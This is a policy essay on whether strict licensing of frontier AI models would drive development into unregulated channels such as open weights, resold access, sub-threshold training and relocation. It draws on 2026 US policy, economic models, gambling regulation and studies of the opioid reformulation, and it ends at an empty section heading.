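# How strict licensing of AI models could drive development into unregulated channels

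## What AI licensing means and where development could go instead

AI licensing requires a developer to have government permission before training or releasing a model. The government can refuse that permission or withdraw it later. Most proposals would apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Supporters compare licensing to the approval of medicines and aircraft. Critics reply that AI models are far easier to copy and move than either, so strict rules would push developers and users into unregulated channels. These channels are legal or illegal ways to build or use a model without the licensing authority's supervision.

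Some AI development would move into unregulated channels under almost any rule. People disagree about how much would move, and whether it would be dangerous enough to undo the good that licensing does among those who stay. The question is harder to answer than it needs to be because people use "licensing" for nearly any strict AI rule, and "going underground" for anything from choosing a different chatbot to hiding a data centre.

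### Licensing and the milder alternatives

Much of the debate goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes. The paper treated a licence as the strictest of several tools. The tools proposed by the paper and its critics differ mainly in what the government can do and when.

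| Tool | What the developer must do | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell an authority that a model or training run exists | Keep track of who is building what |
| Disclosure | Report facts about the model, its tests and its accidents | Act on the information and penalise missing reports |
| Auditing | Open its models and procedures to an outside examiner | Compare the developer's conduct with a standard |
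| Liability | Pay for harm that it causes | Let courts assign blame afterwards |
| Licensing | Obtain permission and keep meeting its conditions | Refuse or withdraw permission before any harm occurs |

A developer that needs a licence must wait for approval before releasing a model, whereas one that only has to register, report, submit to audits and accept liability can release it on the day it chooses. The wait and the chance of refusal give developers a reason to look for a route that doesn't require a licence.

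Anderljung and colleagues also described a middle option, in which a supervisory authority fines firms that break mandatory safety standards, names them publicly or bars them from the market. Those penalties follow a breach, whereas licensing requires firms to get approval beforehand. They still thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that requiring licences for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

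### Permission to release and permission to train

A deployment licence works much like drug approval. The developer finishes the model, shows the regulator that it meets safety standards, and only then offers it widely. Anderljung and colleagues saw a need for this because dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning and developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use. Models also spread beyond their intended users. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights (the trained parameters that make a model work) of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

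But a check at release may come too late. Thieves can steal a model before its developer releases it. Developers also try models out on contractors and use them internally, and they never sell some models because they use them to produce something else. A development licence would therefore cover training itself. Its conditions might include security against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. Precedents are rarer at this stage, but the United States requires a special certificate for testing experimental aircraft and requires most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens to register.

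*Certified Safe* (2024) tries to combine both licences in one procedure, modelled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. The procedure would apply to training runs above a large threshold of compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Before such a run, the developer would apply for a training authorisation, supplying details of the model, a timetable, a forecast of how the model's abilities will progress and proof of agreed security measures. While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator would list the requirements for legal release, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. After training, the experiments would be run and their results checked. A model that passes would receive a deployment card, which sets the conditions of its release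 and the safeguards that must stay in place afterwards.

The historical argument for such a scheme rests on the Elixir Sulfanilamide disaster of 1937. An American firm sold a medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required drug makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

The choice between the two licences affects displacement. If only deployment requires a licence, a company can legally build a powerful model for its own use without one. A development licence closes that gap, but the regulator must then find training runs that developers choose not to report. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including use inside the company, first among five major obstacles, and includes better tracking and detection of compute among its three most urgent recommendations.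 So the tools for enforcing a development licence still needed building when the scheme was published.

### The American system in 2026

The United States has no federal law that requires a licence for AI models. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days and help to choose the "trusted partners" who will receive the model early. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days of access, according to a commentator in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

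The 30 days run before release to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, based on a classified test of their hacking ability. There is no compute threshold, so a developer cannot avoid coverage simply by training with less computing power. It can decline to take part, at least on paper, because the order expressly disclaims any authority for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

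The framework remains secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would use it. Large companies had read the rules by September, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models covered among the things outsiders could not establish. The administration then declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, The Information reported in early November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

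The government was influencing model releases before the formal process was in place. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request. The White House approved the organisations that got access, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. OpenAI complied but said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

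Analysts call this de facto licensing, meaning that the system is voluntary on paper but developers wait for government approval in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* puts most weight on the Commerce Department's use of export controls, two weeks before GPT-5.6, to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and a related model. After that, a request from the government carried an implicit threat. On this reading, the administration now sets the standard a model must meet and decides who gets it early and when everyone else does, all without explicit authority from Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, has quite different politics, but its *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the order as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Lawyers have given a less dramatic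 reason for developers to take part. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* points out that a company that stays out risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

The label "licensing" fits the largest American companies best. The public evidence for it is mainly one forced withdrawal and one staged release, in which the reported approval came only twelve days after the preview. No public evidence shows what would happen to a small developer that published a capable model without asking first. The administration also still officially favours self-regulation. At the end of September, six companies signed a White House commitment built on independent audits and internal controls. Duball took this as a sign that self-regulation would continue, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

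The system's secrecy may drive development elsewhere as much as its strictness does. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, complained of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS carried. A developer that cannot find out whether a rule covers its model cannot plan to comply with it, and that uncertainty gives it a reason to leave.

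### The argument that licensing will backfire

The displacement argument is older than the American system. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) observed in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that a malicious developer can ignore the requirement and train a model anyway. To catch such developers, a government would have to monitor data centres and make them report customers who use a great deal of computing power. That works only while dangerous models need so much, and Narayanan and Kapoor expected the need to shrink as chips and algorithms improved. They noted that the computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

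Their second example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models. Its developers trained it on 384 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) for 60 days, and Narayanan and Kapoor put the cost below $1 million. At the hourly prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10, those roughly 553,000 processor-hours would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Their estimate is therefore at the low end of the range, though bulk buyers generally pay less. The difference hardly affects their argument that licensing would gain a few years at most, after which too many people could afford to build such models for anyone to police them.

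Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, put more weight on motive, arguing that if licensing confines full access to a handful of companies, everyone who has to compete with them will have a strong reason to get it too. Some would use theft, bribery or blackmail, since model weights are easy to copy. Others would train their own frontier model, which he estimated would cost about $100 million, an amount that large companies and most governments could afford. Volunteers might also pool their gaming computers over the internet, though he conceded that organising them would be hard. He preferred to regulate uses of AI, through liability and through disclosure when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure.

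Howard predicts that organisations unable to legally offer their models to the public would keep them private, in the hands of people with money or few scruples, which is not quite a black market. The 2026 version of the argument is more about competition between countries. According to RANE's analysis, limits on the release and export of American models threaten to slow innovation at home and let Chinese rivals win in foreign markets.

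None of these writers measured displacement. They reasoned from costs and incentives, and in 2023 there was no AI licence for anyone to flee.

Defenders of licensing answer that frontier training is too expensive and too conspicuous to hide. *Certified Safe* reports that the largest investment in training a single model rose from $600,000 in 2017 to more than $100 million by 2024, and is expected to reach $1 billion by 2027. Few organisations can spend that much, so a regulator would have few models to inspect. IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* stresses that compute is also a bottleneck for every major AI company in every country, both for training models and for serving them to customers. Thousands of specialised chips need a supplier, a building and a power connection, each of which can be traced.

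Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* also argues that a US ban can restrict distribution. People who want a banned model still have to download it from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the ban can reach all of those companies. The piece compares the objection to licensing with the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Its argument is weaker for copies that people have already downloaded and for hosts and cloud providers outside US jurisdiction.

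The two sides are partly talking about different costs. The cost of training the best model in the world has risen, while the cost of matching any given older model has fallen, and both trends can continue. If the danger comes from the newest models, a licence aimed at them covers only a few companies, all spending heavily. If it comes from a fixed ability, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, more developers can reach it each year and a licence can only delay its spread. A defender of licensing could accept this and still want the delay, because other precautions take time to put in place. Anderljung and colleagues, for example, wanted DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

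### Four routes out of a licensed market

The simplest way to avoid licensing is to use an **open-weight model**, whose trained parameters anyone can download and then run or modify on suitable hardware. Downloading such a model is usually legal. A licensing law could forbid developers to publish new weights without permission, and could also ban hosting or using open-weight models, but copies already on private machines would be hard to recall.

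**Resold access** is access to a model that someone with an approved account sells to people whom the provider or the government has shut out. Most of the strongest models run on their providers' own computers, and software sends them requests through an interface called an API. Reselling this access creates a grey market, a trade in a genuine product through sellers whom the maker or the law has not authorised. It usually breaks the provider's terms of service, and also the law where export controls or sanctions bar the buyer. The model stays on a supervised computer, but the provider can no longer see who is using it.

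**Training out of the regulator's sight** covers one illegal practice and one legal one. A developer breaks a licensing law if it secretly trains a model above the law's compute threshold. Keeping the training run just below the threshold is legal, even if better algorithms have made the model as capable as those the threshold was meant to cover.

The last route is **relocation**, or jurisdictional arbitrage, in which a company moves an activity to a country or state with weaker rules while still serving the same customers. Setting up abroad is generally legal. Lawmakers can reduce the advantage by requiring a licence for sales, so that a company training models overseas still needs permission to serve customers at home. Export rules may also limit the chips or weights it can take with it. Moving abroad doesn't always avoid regulation, since the European Union and China have their own AI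 rules.

Much of the displacement would therefore be lawful. Prosecutors can pursue secret training and some kinds of resale, but they have no case against users who download older open-weight models or developers that stay under the threshold, unless lawmakers change the rule.

### Users, developers and total risk

Evidence that people have taken one of these routes can mean different things. The mildest outcome is that users switch products. A software company that had planned to build on GPT-5.6 in late June 2026 could have used another model for two weeks. It would have stayed in the supervised market if it chose another American company's product, but an open-weight model would have taken it outside that market without any developer having to move.

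Moving development is a bigger step than changing a supplier. Developers would have to shift training, staff or releases to another country, or carry on in secret, which costs much more. OpenAI responded to the request over GPT-5.6 by staying and working with the government towards a wider release. A surge in downloads of foreign models would be good evidence that users are switching, but not that developers are moving.

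Licensing raises total risk only if the harm it adds outside the licensed market exceeds the harm it prevents inside it. That depends on how capable the outside models are, what safeguards they have and who seeks them out. Ten thousand office workers who switch to a weaker open-weight model to draft emails may add almost no danger, while one well-funded group that secretly trains a model to attack power grids could add a great deal.

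## When leaving the licensed market pays

A developer facing a licensing rule can get a licence, work without one or give up the activity. Economists usually treat this choice as a comparison of costs and revenues, which helps predict who will leave the licensed market. Total harm also depends on how dangerous those developers become after they leave.

### The developer's choice

A developer that cares only about money stays licensed if

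R_L − C ≥ R_U − pF − T

R_L is the developer's expected earnings as a licence holder, and R_U is its expected earnings outside the licensed market, both after ordinary running costs. C is the cost of compliance, including the cost of delay. The developer faces a penalty of size F with probability p, so its expected penalty is pF. T is the extra cost of working outside the licensed market, such as the cost of using worse hardware and losing customers and investors who avoid unlicensed suppliers.

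Rearranged, the condition gives the highest compliance cost a developer will accept:

C ≤ (R_L − R_U) + pF + T

Suppose a start-up could earn $10 million with a licence and $8 million without one, and expects $1 million in penalties and $1 million in extra costs if it operates without one. It will pay up to $4 million to comply. A large laboratory that could earn $1 billion with a licence and $200 million without one would pay more than $800 million. A $5 million licensing procedure would drive the start-up out of the licensed market but have little effect on the laboratory.

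Some formal models of AI regulation use similar conditions. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a provider enters the regulated market only if the best return it can expect there exceeds the entry fee. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) analyses a rule that requires developers to open their models to a set degree. The penalty needed for compliance rises in proportion to the strictness of the requirement. If the penalty is too low, the developer keeps its model closed and pays the penalty. If the penalty and the requirement are both very high, it releases nothing. Similarly, a developer gives up in the inequality above when both sides are negative.

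Existing rules give a rough idea of C and F. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the European Union's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. The Act's heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. If a company would earn the same either way and T were zero, spending €400,000 on compliance would be worthwhile once the chance of paying a €35 million fine passed about 1.1%.

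A start-up with only €1 million can't pay €35 million, however. Bankruptcy limits its loss to that €1 million, so the chance of punishment would have to reach 40% to have the same effect. Lawyers call offenders who cannot pay "judgment proof" (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, *The Market for Illegal Goods*, 2006). Fines also fail when the offender is out of reach. The chairman of the Dutch gambling regulator said it hardly ever collects its fines on illegal operators (Tupikova, *KSA Works on an EU White List With Google*, 2026).

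Delay can cost a company more than paperwork does. If the American government used its full 30 days of early access, a start-up with six months of funding would spend a sixth of that money waiting.

For the legal routes out, pF is zero, so only lost revenue and extra costs can hold a developer back.

### Who has most to lose by leaving

The terms differ so much between developers that one rule can bind some and barely touch others. The table gives the likely pattern.

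| Developer | Revenue advantage of a licence | Compliance cost | Expected penalty | Extra cost outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | Very large, because big customers want a lawful supplier | High, but small beside revenue | High, because it is visible and has assets | High, because it needs many chips and outside investors |
| Start-up | Moderate, or small if its customers are abroad | Possibly more than a year's revenue | Limited by bankruptcy | Moderate, and lower if it builds on an open-weight model |
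| Hobbyist | Usually none | Prohibitive even when modest | Low, because the authority would struggle to find it | Almost none for modifying a downloaded model, very high for frontier training |
| Criminal | Often negative, because a licence would expose the business | Irrelevant if it could never qualify | Small beside the penalties it already risks | Low for using a model, high for building one |

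A large laboratory has the most to lose by going underground. It has more reason to relocate than to operate in secret, since relocating lets it keep its investors and perhaps its customers. Hobbyists don't work mainly for money. Someone who modifies models for pleasure or reputation may value openness itself, which would raise R_U.

A criminal counts as displaced if new identity checks drive them from an ordinary commercial model to an unlicensed one, but not if they were already training models in secret before the licensing law took effect.

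### Punishment and the price of illegal supply

Becker, Murphy and Grossman worked out what enforcement does to a whole market, using illegal drugs as their main example. They assumed that many suppliers compete and that each unit costs the same to produce. The market price then has to cover the cost of lawful production, the cost of hiding, the goods that the police confiscate and the punishment of those they catch. In symbols,

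P = (c + A)(1 + θ) + θF

where c is the legal cost per unit and A is the extra cost of operating illegally, including the loss of courts to enforce contracts. F is the punishment per unit, and θ is the odds of capture, p/(1 − p). A is close to T in the developer's inequality.

Suppose a unit costs $100 to make legally, hiding adds $20, the punishment is equivalent to a $200 fine, and the chance of capture is 20%, so θ is 0.25. The price rises to $200. Of the extra $100, hiding accounts for $20, confiscation for $30 and punishment for $50.

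When enforcement raises prices, the effect on total spending depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in purchases for each 1% change in price. Becker and colleagues put the elasticity for illegal drugs at around −0.5, but warn that reliable estimates do not exist. At that value, a 10% price rise cuts purchases by about 5% and raises total spending by about 4.5%. Competing suppliers spend what they take in, so tougher enforcement draws more resources into the illegal trade even as drug use falls. Suppliers who escape capture also make larger profits, which can pay for bribery and violence.

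With an elasticity of demand of −0.5, a ban is worth enforcing only if the harm that drug use does to others is more than twice its value to users, even if enforcement costs the government nothing. Inelastic demand also makes the government's enforcement costs grow faster, because there is still a large illegal trade to police.

Drug sellers must produce and move every dose, so enforcement adds to the cost of each one. An AI developer, by contrast, can train a model once and then copy it for almost nothing. Punishment can make secret training more expensive, but it has little effect on the price of another copy of a model already in circulation. Demand may also differ from demand for drugs. Most users could switch to a licensed model if an unlicensed one became expensive or risky, which makes their demand elastic, but people refused by every licensed provider don't have that option.

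Becker and colleagues also compared a ban with a tax on legal sales. A taxed producer can pay and stay legal, so enforcement only has to make illegal production more expensive than legal production. They concluded that a tax could reduce consumption more than the best possible ban, even though some producers might try to evade it. The proof assumes that the government can punish tax evaders severely enough and that making the good illegal does not itself greatly reduce demand.

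A licence that developers can obtain works much like the tax, with C as the cost of staying legal. Refusing a licence works like the ban, because the refused developer has no licensed revenue to protect and stops only if pF + T is at least as large as R_U. A regulator that refuses many applications therefore needs much stronger enforcement than one that sets costly but achievable conditions.

### How much displacement cancels the benefit

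Let h_0 be the average harm from one unit of AI activity before the rule, h_L the harm from a unit under licence and h_U the harm from a unit outside. A share e of the old activity stops altogether, a share d moves outside and the rest becomes licensed. Total harm per unit of the original activity is then

h_L(1 − e − d) + h_U d

Setting this equal to h_0 gives the break-even displacement, the share that can leave before the extra harm outside cancels the harm prevented inside:

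d* = (h_0 − h_L(1 − e)) / (h_U − h_L)

The table shows how much displacement the rule can withstand if h_0 is 1 and licensing cuts harm to 0.4. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured these quantities for AI.

| Harm per unit outside (h_U) | Break-even if nobody stops (e = 0) | Break-even if a fifth stops (e = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Out of reach |
| 1.5 | 55% | 62% |
| 4 | 17% | 19% |
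| 10 | 6% | 7% |

If developers who leave the licensed market do no more harm than they did before licensing, total harm cannot rise, even if every developer leaves. In that extreme case, licensing would add expense and achieve nothing. A critic who predicts more total harm must therefore explain why leaving would make developers more dangerous. Developers might, for example, drop safety tests or lose contact with researchers who report flaws.

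The break-even point also depends on how well the licence works. If licensed activity caused 0.9 units of harm instead of 0.4, displacement of 17% would cancel the benefit even with h_U at only 1.5. Loosening a licence may keep more developers in the licensed market, but it also makes the licence less effective at reducing harm there. The formula includes only harm, so if useful work stops, the result can improve even though society loses the benefits of that work.

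Averages are a poor guide when one developer could cause a catastrophe. Suppose 100 developers each cause one unit of harm before the rule. Afterwards, 95 take licences and cause 0.4 each, four leave and cause 1.5 each, and one leaves and causes 100. Total harm rises from 100 to 144, although only 5% of developers left. The formula still works if h_U includes the last developer, which raises the average outside to 21.2 and lowers the break-even point to about 3%. But nobody could have known that average before the disaster, and anyone who surveyed the other four would have estimated a break-even point of 55%.

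The effect of licensing depends on what the dangerous developer would have done without the rule. If it would have caused 100 units of harm anyway, licensing reduced the total from 199 to 144. Only harm that the rule provokes counts against licensing. Evidence that a malicious group evaded the rule would show that enforcement failed, but it wouldn't show that the rule made the group more dangerous.

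### The iron law of prohibition

The "iron law of prohibition", a theory from drug policy, suggests why h_U might rise. It holds that tougher enforcement makes the prohibited substance more potent. A letter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains it as an extension of the Alchian–Allen effect. Adding the same fixed cost to a weak product and a strong one makes the strong one relatively cheaper.

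Suppose smuggling adds $10 to the cost of every bottle. That is $10 a drink for a bottle of beer that holds one drink, but 50 cents a drink for a bottle of spirits that holds 20. Smugglers therefore prefer spirits, which are also easier to hide.

The letter goes further and claims that smugglers carried only liquor during American alcohol Prohibition. Becker and colleagues, however, describe illegal suppliers delivering both beer and liquor, which suggests only a partial shift toward liquor. They also found that most legal brewers and distillers left the business. Their replacements were better at evading or bribing the police and the courts.

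Potency can also rise without prohibition. The letter attributes stronger cannabis to the marijuana ban, but for-profit legalisation has also raised potency, while lowering prices, according to research by Caulkins and Reuter that Aziani (2026) summarises. Sellers in a legal market may compete on strength. A rise in potency after a ban is therefore weak evidence for the iron law unless potency rose less where the product stayed legal. This objection is harder to apply to opioids, where users moved from prescription pills to heroin and fentanyl.

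Applied to AI, the theory could predict either larger or smaller secret training runs. If the penalty for secret training is the same regardless of model size, a developer willing to risk it has a reason to build a model powerful enough to justify the risk. But if larger training runs are easier to detect, the developer has a reason to build a smaller model or find a more efficient training method.

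### Fewer users, more of them lawbreakers

A restriction can reduce use and still leave lawbreakers with a larger share of it. Suppose 1,000 people use a tool and 20 of them break the law. A new rule leads 600 lawful users to stop, while the lawbreakers carry on. Their share rises from 2% to 5%, although there are still 20 of them and no lawful users have gone underground.

This composition effect can make a successful rule look like a failure. Harm depends on how many lawbreakers there are and what they do, and neither has changed in this example. Having fewer innocent users to rule out may even help the police. The concern is more serious if the restriction also removes lawful users who would have built defences or noticed misuse.

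Gambling regulators track a related quantity called the channelling rate. The Swedish Gambling Authority (Spelinspektionen)'s *Channelling level on the Swedish gambling market in 2024* (2025) defines it as the proportion of Swedes' gambling that takes place with operators holding a Swedish licence. For 2025, the authority put the rate at 84% of revenue in the part of the market open to competition, down from 85% in 2024 and 86% in 2023.

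*Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (Spelinspektionen, 2026) estimates the licensed share of Swedish gambling by averaging the results of two methods. A survey of gamblers gave 89%, and an estimate of revenue based on internet traffic gave 78%. Many gamblers don't know whether a site has a licence, and the traffic method assumes that a visit to an unlicensed site brings in as much money as a visit to a licensed one. A change of one percentage point in the average therefore means little.

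The channelling rate differs from the displacement share because it describes everyone in the market today, including people who never used a legal supplier. Before Sweden reformed its market in 2019, the rate was well below 50%, so licensing coincided with a large move into the supervised market. The rate also falls when customers of licensed suppliers stop altogether. If all activity was legal at first, and a fifth of it then stopped while a tenth moved outside the licensed market, the channelling rate would be 87.5%.

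In the Swedish survey, the most common specific reason people gave for gambling on an unlicensed site was that they were barred from licensed ones through the national self-exclusion register. Only 53 people answered the question, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a protective rule can send some of the people most at risk to the sellers with the fewest safeguards.

The licensed share of the Dutch online gambling market looks much larger when measured by players than by revenue. In the second half of 2025, 91% or 95% of online gamblers used licensed sites, depending on how one counts people who used both licensed and unlicensed ones, according to Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen* (2026). Yet licensed operators took only about 53% of the revenue. The regulator based the player figures on a panel with about 300 online gamblers and the revenue figure on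 Google search volumes, so the exact gap is uncertain. An AI authority that counted users could likewise overestimate how much dangerous activity its licensing system covered, if a few heavy users outside the system accounted for most of that activity.

The Dutch case also shows how hard it is to tell people who stop gambling from those who move to unlicensed operators. The government raised its gambling tax from 30.5% to 34.2% in January 2025 and to 37.8% a year later, according to Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026). Licensed online revenue fell by 18.5% in 2025, which Kansspelautoriteit's *Factsheet jaarverslag 2025* (2026) attributes partly to the tax and partly to playing limits introduced in October 2024. In April 2026 Kansspelautoriteit's chairman said the regulator's own protective measures might have helped the illegal market to grow, according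 to SBC News' *KSA chair warns of black market activity* (2026). Licensed operators' estimated share of the market had fallen from 56% to 53% during 2025.

By October the regulator had a different estimate. It put licensed operators' share of revenue at 59% for 2025 as a whole, up from 54% in 2024 (Evans, 2026, *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue*). If that estimate and the 18.5% fall in licensed revenue are both right, illegal revenue shrank by about a third, and licensed operators lost revenue mainly because people gambled less.

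## How drug markets responded to tighter or costlier legal supply

Between 2010 and 2018, three opioid painkillers became harder to misuse or harder to buy in the United States and Australia. After the first change, heroin deaths rose. After the second, prescription opioids took a larger share of sales on illegal websites. After the third, fewer people needed treatment for poisoning, and few seem to have moved to other opioids. Researchers have studied all three changes closely, so these cases offer better evidence on displacement than anything yet available for AI.

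### The OxyContin reformulation of 2010

OxyContin is a brand-name pill that releases oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine, over 12 hours. People who wanted a quick high crushed the pill and took the whole dose at once. In April 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that is hard to crush or dissolve, and in August it stopped shipping the old one to pharmacies. Patients who swallowed the pill whole could take the new version the same way. No other company could legally make the old pill, so people who had misused it had to adapt to the new one, switch to another drug or stop.

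Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% nationally between 2010 and 2014. Over the same period, heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, after a decade of little change. The timing alone proves little, because states were also monitoring prescriptions more closely and shutting "pill mills", clinics that sold opioids with little scrutiny.

To separate these influences, Alpert, Powell and Pacula, in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states. Before the change, the share of people who had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common. Their basic model was

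Y_st = α_s + γ_t + δ_t M_s + ε_st

Y_st is the number of heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state s and year t, and M_s is the state's rate of OxyContin misuse before the reformulation. The term α_s removes lasting differences between states, γ_t removes changes that affected the whole country, such as cheaper heroin, and ε_st is unexplained variation. The main estimate is δ_t, the extra heroin deaths per 100,000 people associated with each percentage point of earlier misuse, compared with 2009. It was close to zero in every year before the reformulation, then grew through 2013.

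Each additional percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with a 0.8-point larger fall in misuse and 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000, or about 3.1 more deaths per 100,000 for each percentage-point fall in misuse. A one-point fall would be very large, equal to nearly all of Rhode Island's misuse. A more typical difference between states, about 0.23 points of earlier misuse, was associated with 0.57 more heroin deaths per 100,000, which is still large compared with the average of about one per 100,000 before the change.

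Alpert and colleagues estimated that the heroin death rate, which rose by 101% between 2010 and 2013, would have risen by only 21% without the reformulation. The new pill could therefore explain as much as 80% of the increase. That figure is less secure than the comparison between real states because it relies on a hypothetical state where nobody had misused OxyContin.

They also tested several other explanations. The result held when they left out Florida, where authorities were closing pill mills at the time, and when they also left out Kentucky and West Virginia, where dealers had reportedly resold many of Florida's pills. Heroin prices had not fallen further in states with more OxyContin misuse. Cocaine deaths showed no similar pattern, which counts against a general rise in demand for drugs as the explanation.

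Total overdose deaths did not measurably change in the first three years, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest rise or fall. Deaths from oxycodone and similar drugs probably fell, while deaths from heroin and perhaps fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, rose. Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, also attributed the rise in heroin deaths to the new pill. Their working paper concluded that "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death", a line quoted in Axios' *Making opioids harder to abuse led to a spike in heroin overdoses* (2018).

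Heroin is more lethal than OxyContin, so even if well under half of OxyContin users switched to it, the added deaths could have offset the deaths prevented. In a survey of 153 OxyContin users that Alpert and colleagues cite, 33% said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had gone to heroin, or about 23% of the whole group. The sample was small and came from treatment programmes, so the national share could be quite different.

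### Heroin or another legal pill

One objection is that heroin use began to rise before OxyContin was reformulated in 2010, so the reformulation cannot have started the epidemic. Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths edged up from 2007, but argue that this earlier trend does not explain why deaths suddenly accelerated in 2010, or why they did so mainly in states where people had misused OxyContin.

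A more damaging criticism is that the earlier studies could not separate OxyContin from generic oxycodone. *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth, 2021) did so using sales records that became public after The Washington Post won a court order. The records identify the manufacturer of every opioid pill shipped to American pharmacies from 2006 to 2014. They showed that OxyContin was a much smaller part of the market than others had assumed. Its share of oxycodone sales by weight fell from 68% in 2002 to 18% by 2006, after Purdue lost its patent rights in 2004. Generic pills contained the same drug, and people could still crush them.

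Zhang and Guth compared 379 metropolitan areas instead of 50 states. They estimated each area's exposure to a drug by multiplying its sales there in 2009 by the share of people in the state who had ever misused it. After the reformulation, sales of generic oxycodone rose most where OxyContin misuse had been high. In those areas, by a rough calculation, generic pills replaced 68% of the lost OxyContin sales.

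Zhang and Guth found that exposure to generic oxycodone predicted later heroin deaths, and that exposure to OxyContin did not once they accounted for the generic. Each additional standard deviation of exposure to the generic was associated with a 40.8% rise in heroin deaths by 2012, relative to the 2009 level. When they left the generic out, they reproduced earlier researchers' result, in which OxyContin appeared to drive the deaths. They concluded that OxyContin's reformulation had no overall effect on deaths from heroin or other opioids.

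Their own measure is weakened by the national drug survey not asking about generic oxycodone, so they used answers about three older brands, Percocet, Percodan and Tylox. They argue that many people who misused generic pills would have said yes when asked about these brands, because the street name for the pills was "Percs". That is plausible, but much of the result depends on it. Areas with high exposure to one drug also tended to have high exposure to the other, which makes the effects of the two drugs hard to separate.

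Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, studied 9,419 opioid deaths between 2005 and 2020 in West Virginia, where the medical examiner runs detailed drug screening on suspected overdoses. They looked for the event that best matched the shift from deaths involving prescription drugs to deaths involving heroin and fentanyl. OxyContin was reformulated in the third quarter of 2010, and total shipments of oxycodone and hydrocodone pills peaked and began to fall a year later. The peak in shipments matched the shift better than the reformulation did. But when measured by strength instead of number of pills, shipments peaked at the end of 2012, and that date matched worse than the reformulation in most of the comparisons.

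The two accounts imply different rules for licensing. If Alpert and colleagues are right, restricting one popular product sent some of its users straight to an illegal market. In Zhang and Guth's account, most moved first to a legal rival that the restriction didn't cover, which suggests that a wider restriction would have worked better. The West Virginia data cast some doubt on that remedy, because illegal opioids took a growing share of deaths there after the whole legal supply began to shrink.

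The longer-run evidence is more discouraging. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that the reformulation led illegal drug markets to grow and change over a longer period. On this view, new customers give dealers a reason to expand. However, Powell and Pacula also compared states by their earlier OxyContin misuse, so Zhang and Guth's criticism about generic pills applies to this result too. Alpert and colleagues had suggested, more hopefully, that a pill that is hard to abuse might create fewer new addicts over time, even if it harmed existing ones.

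### Hydrocodone and the darknet

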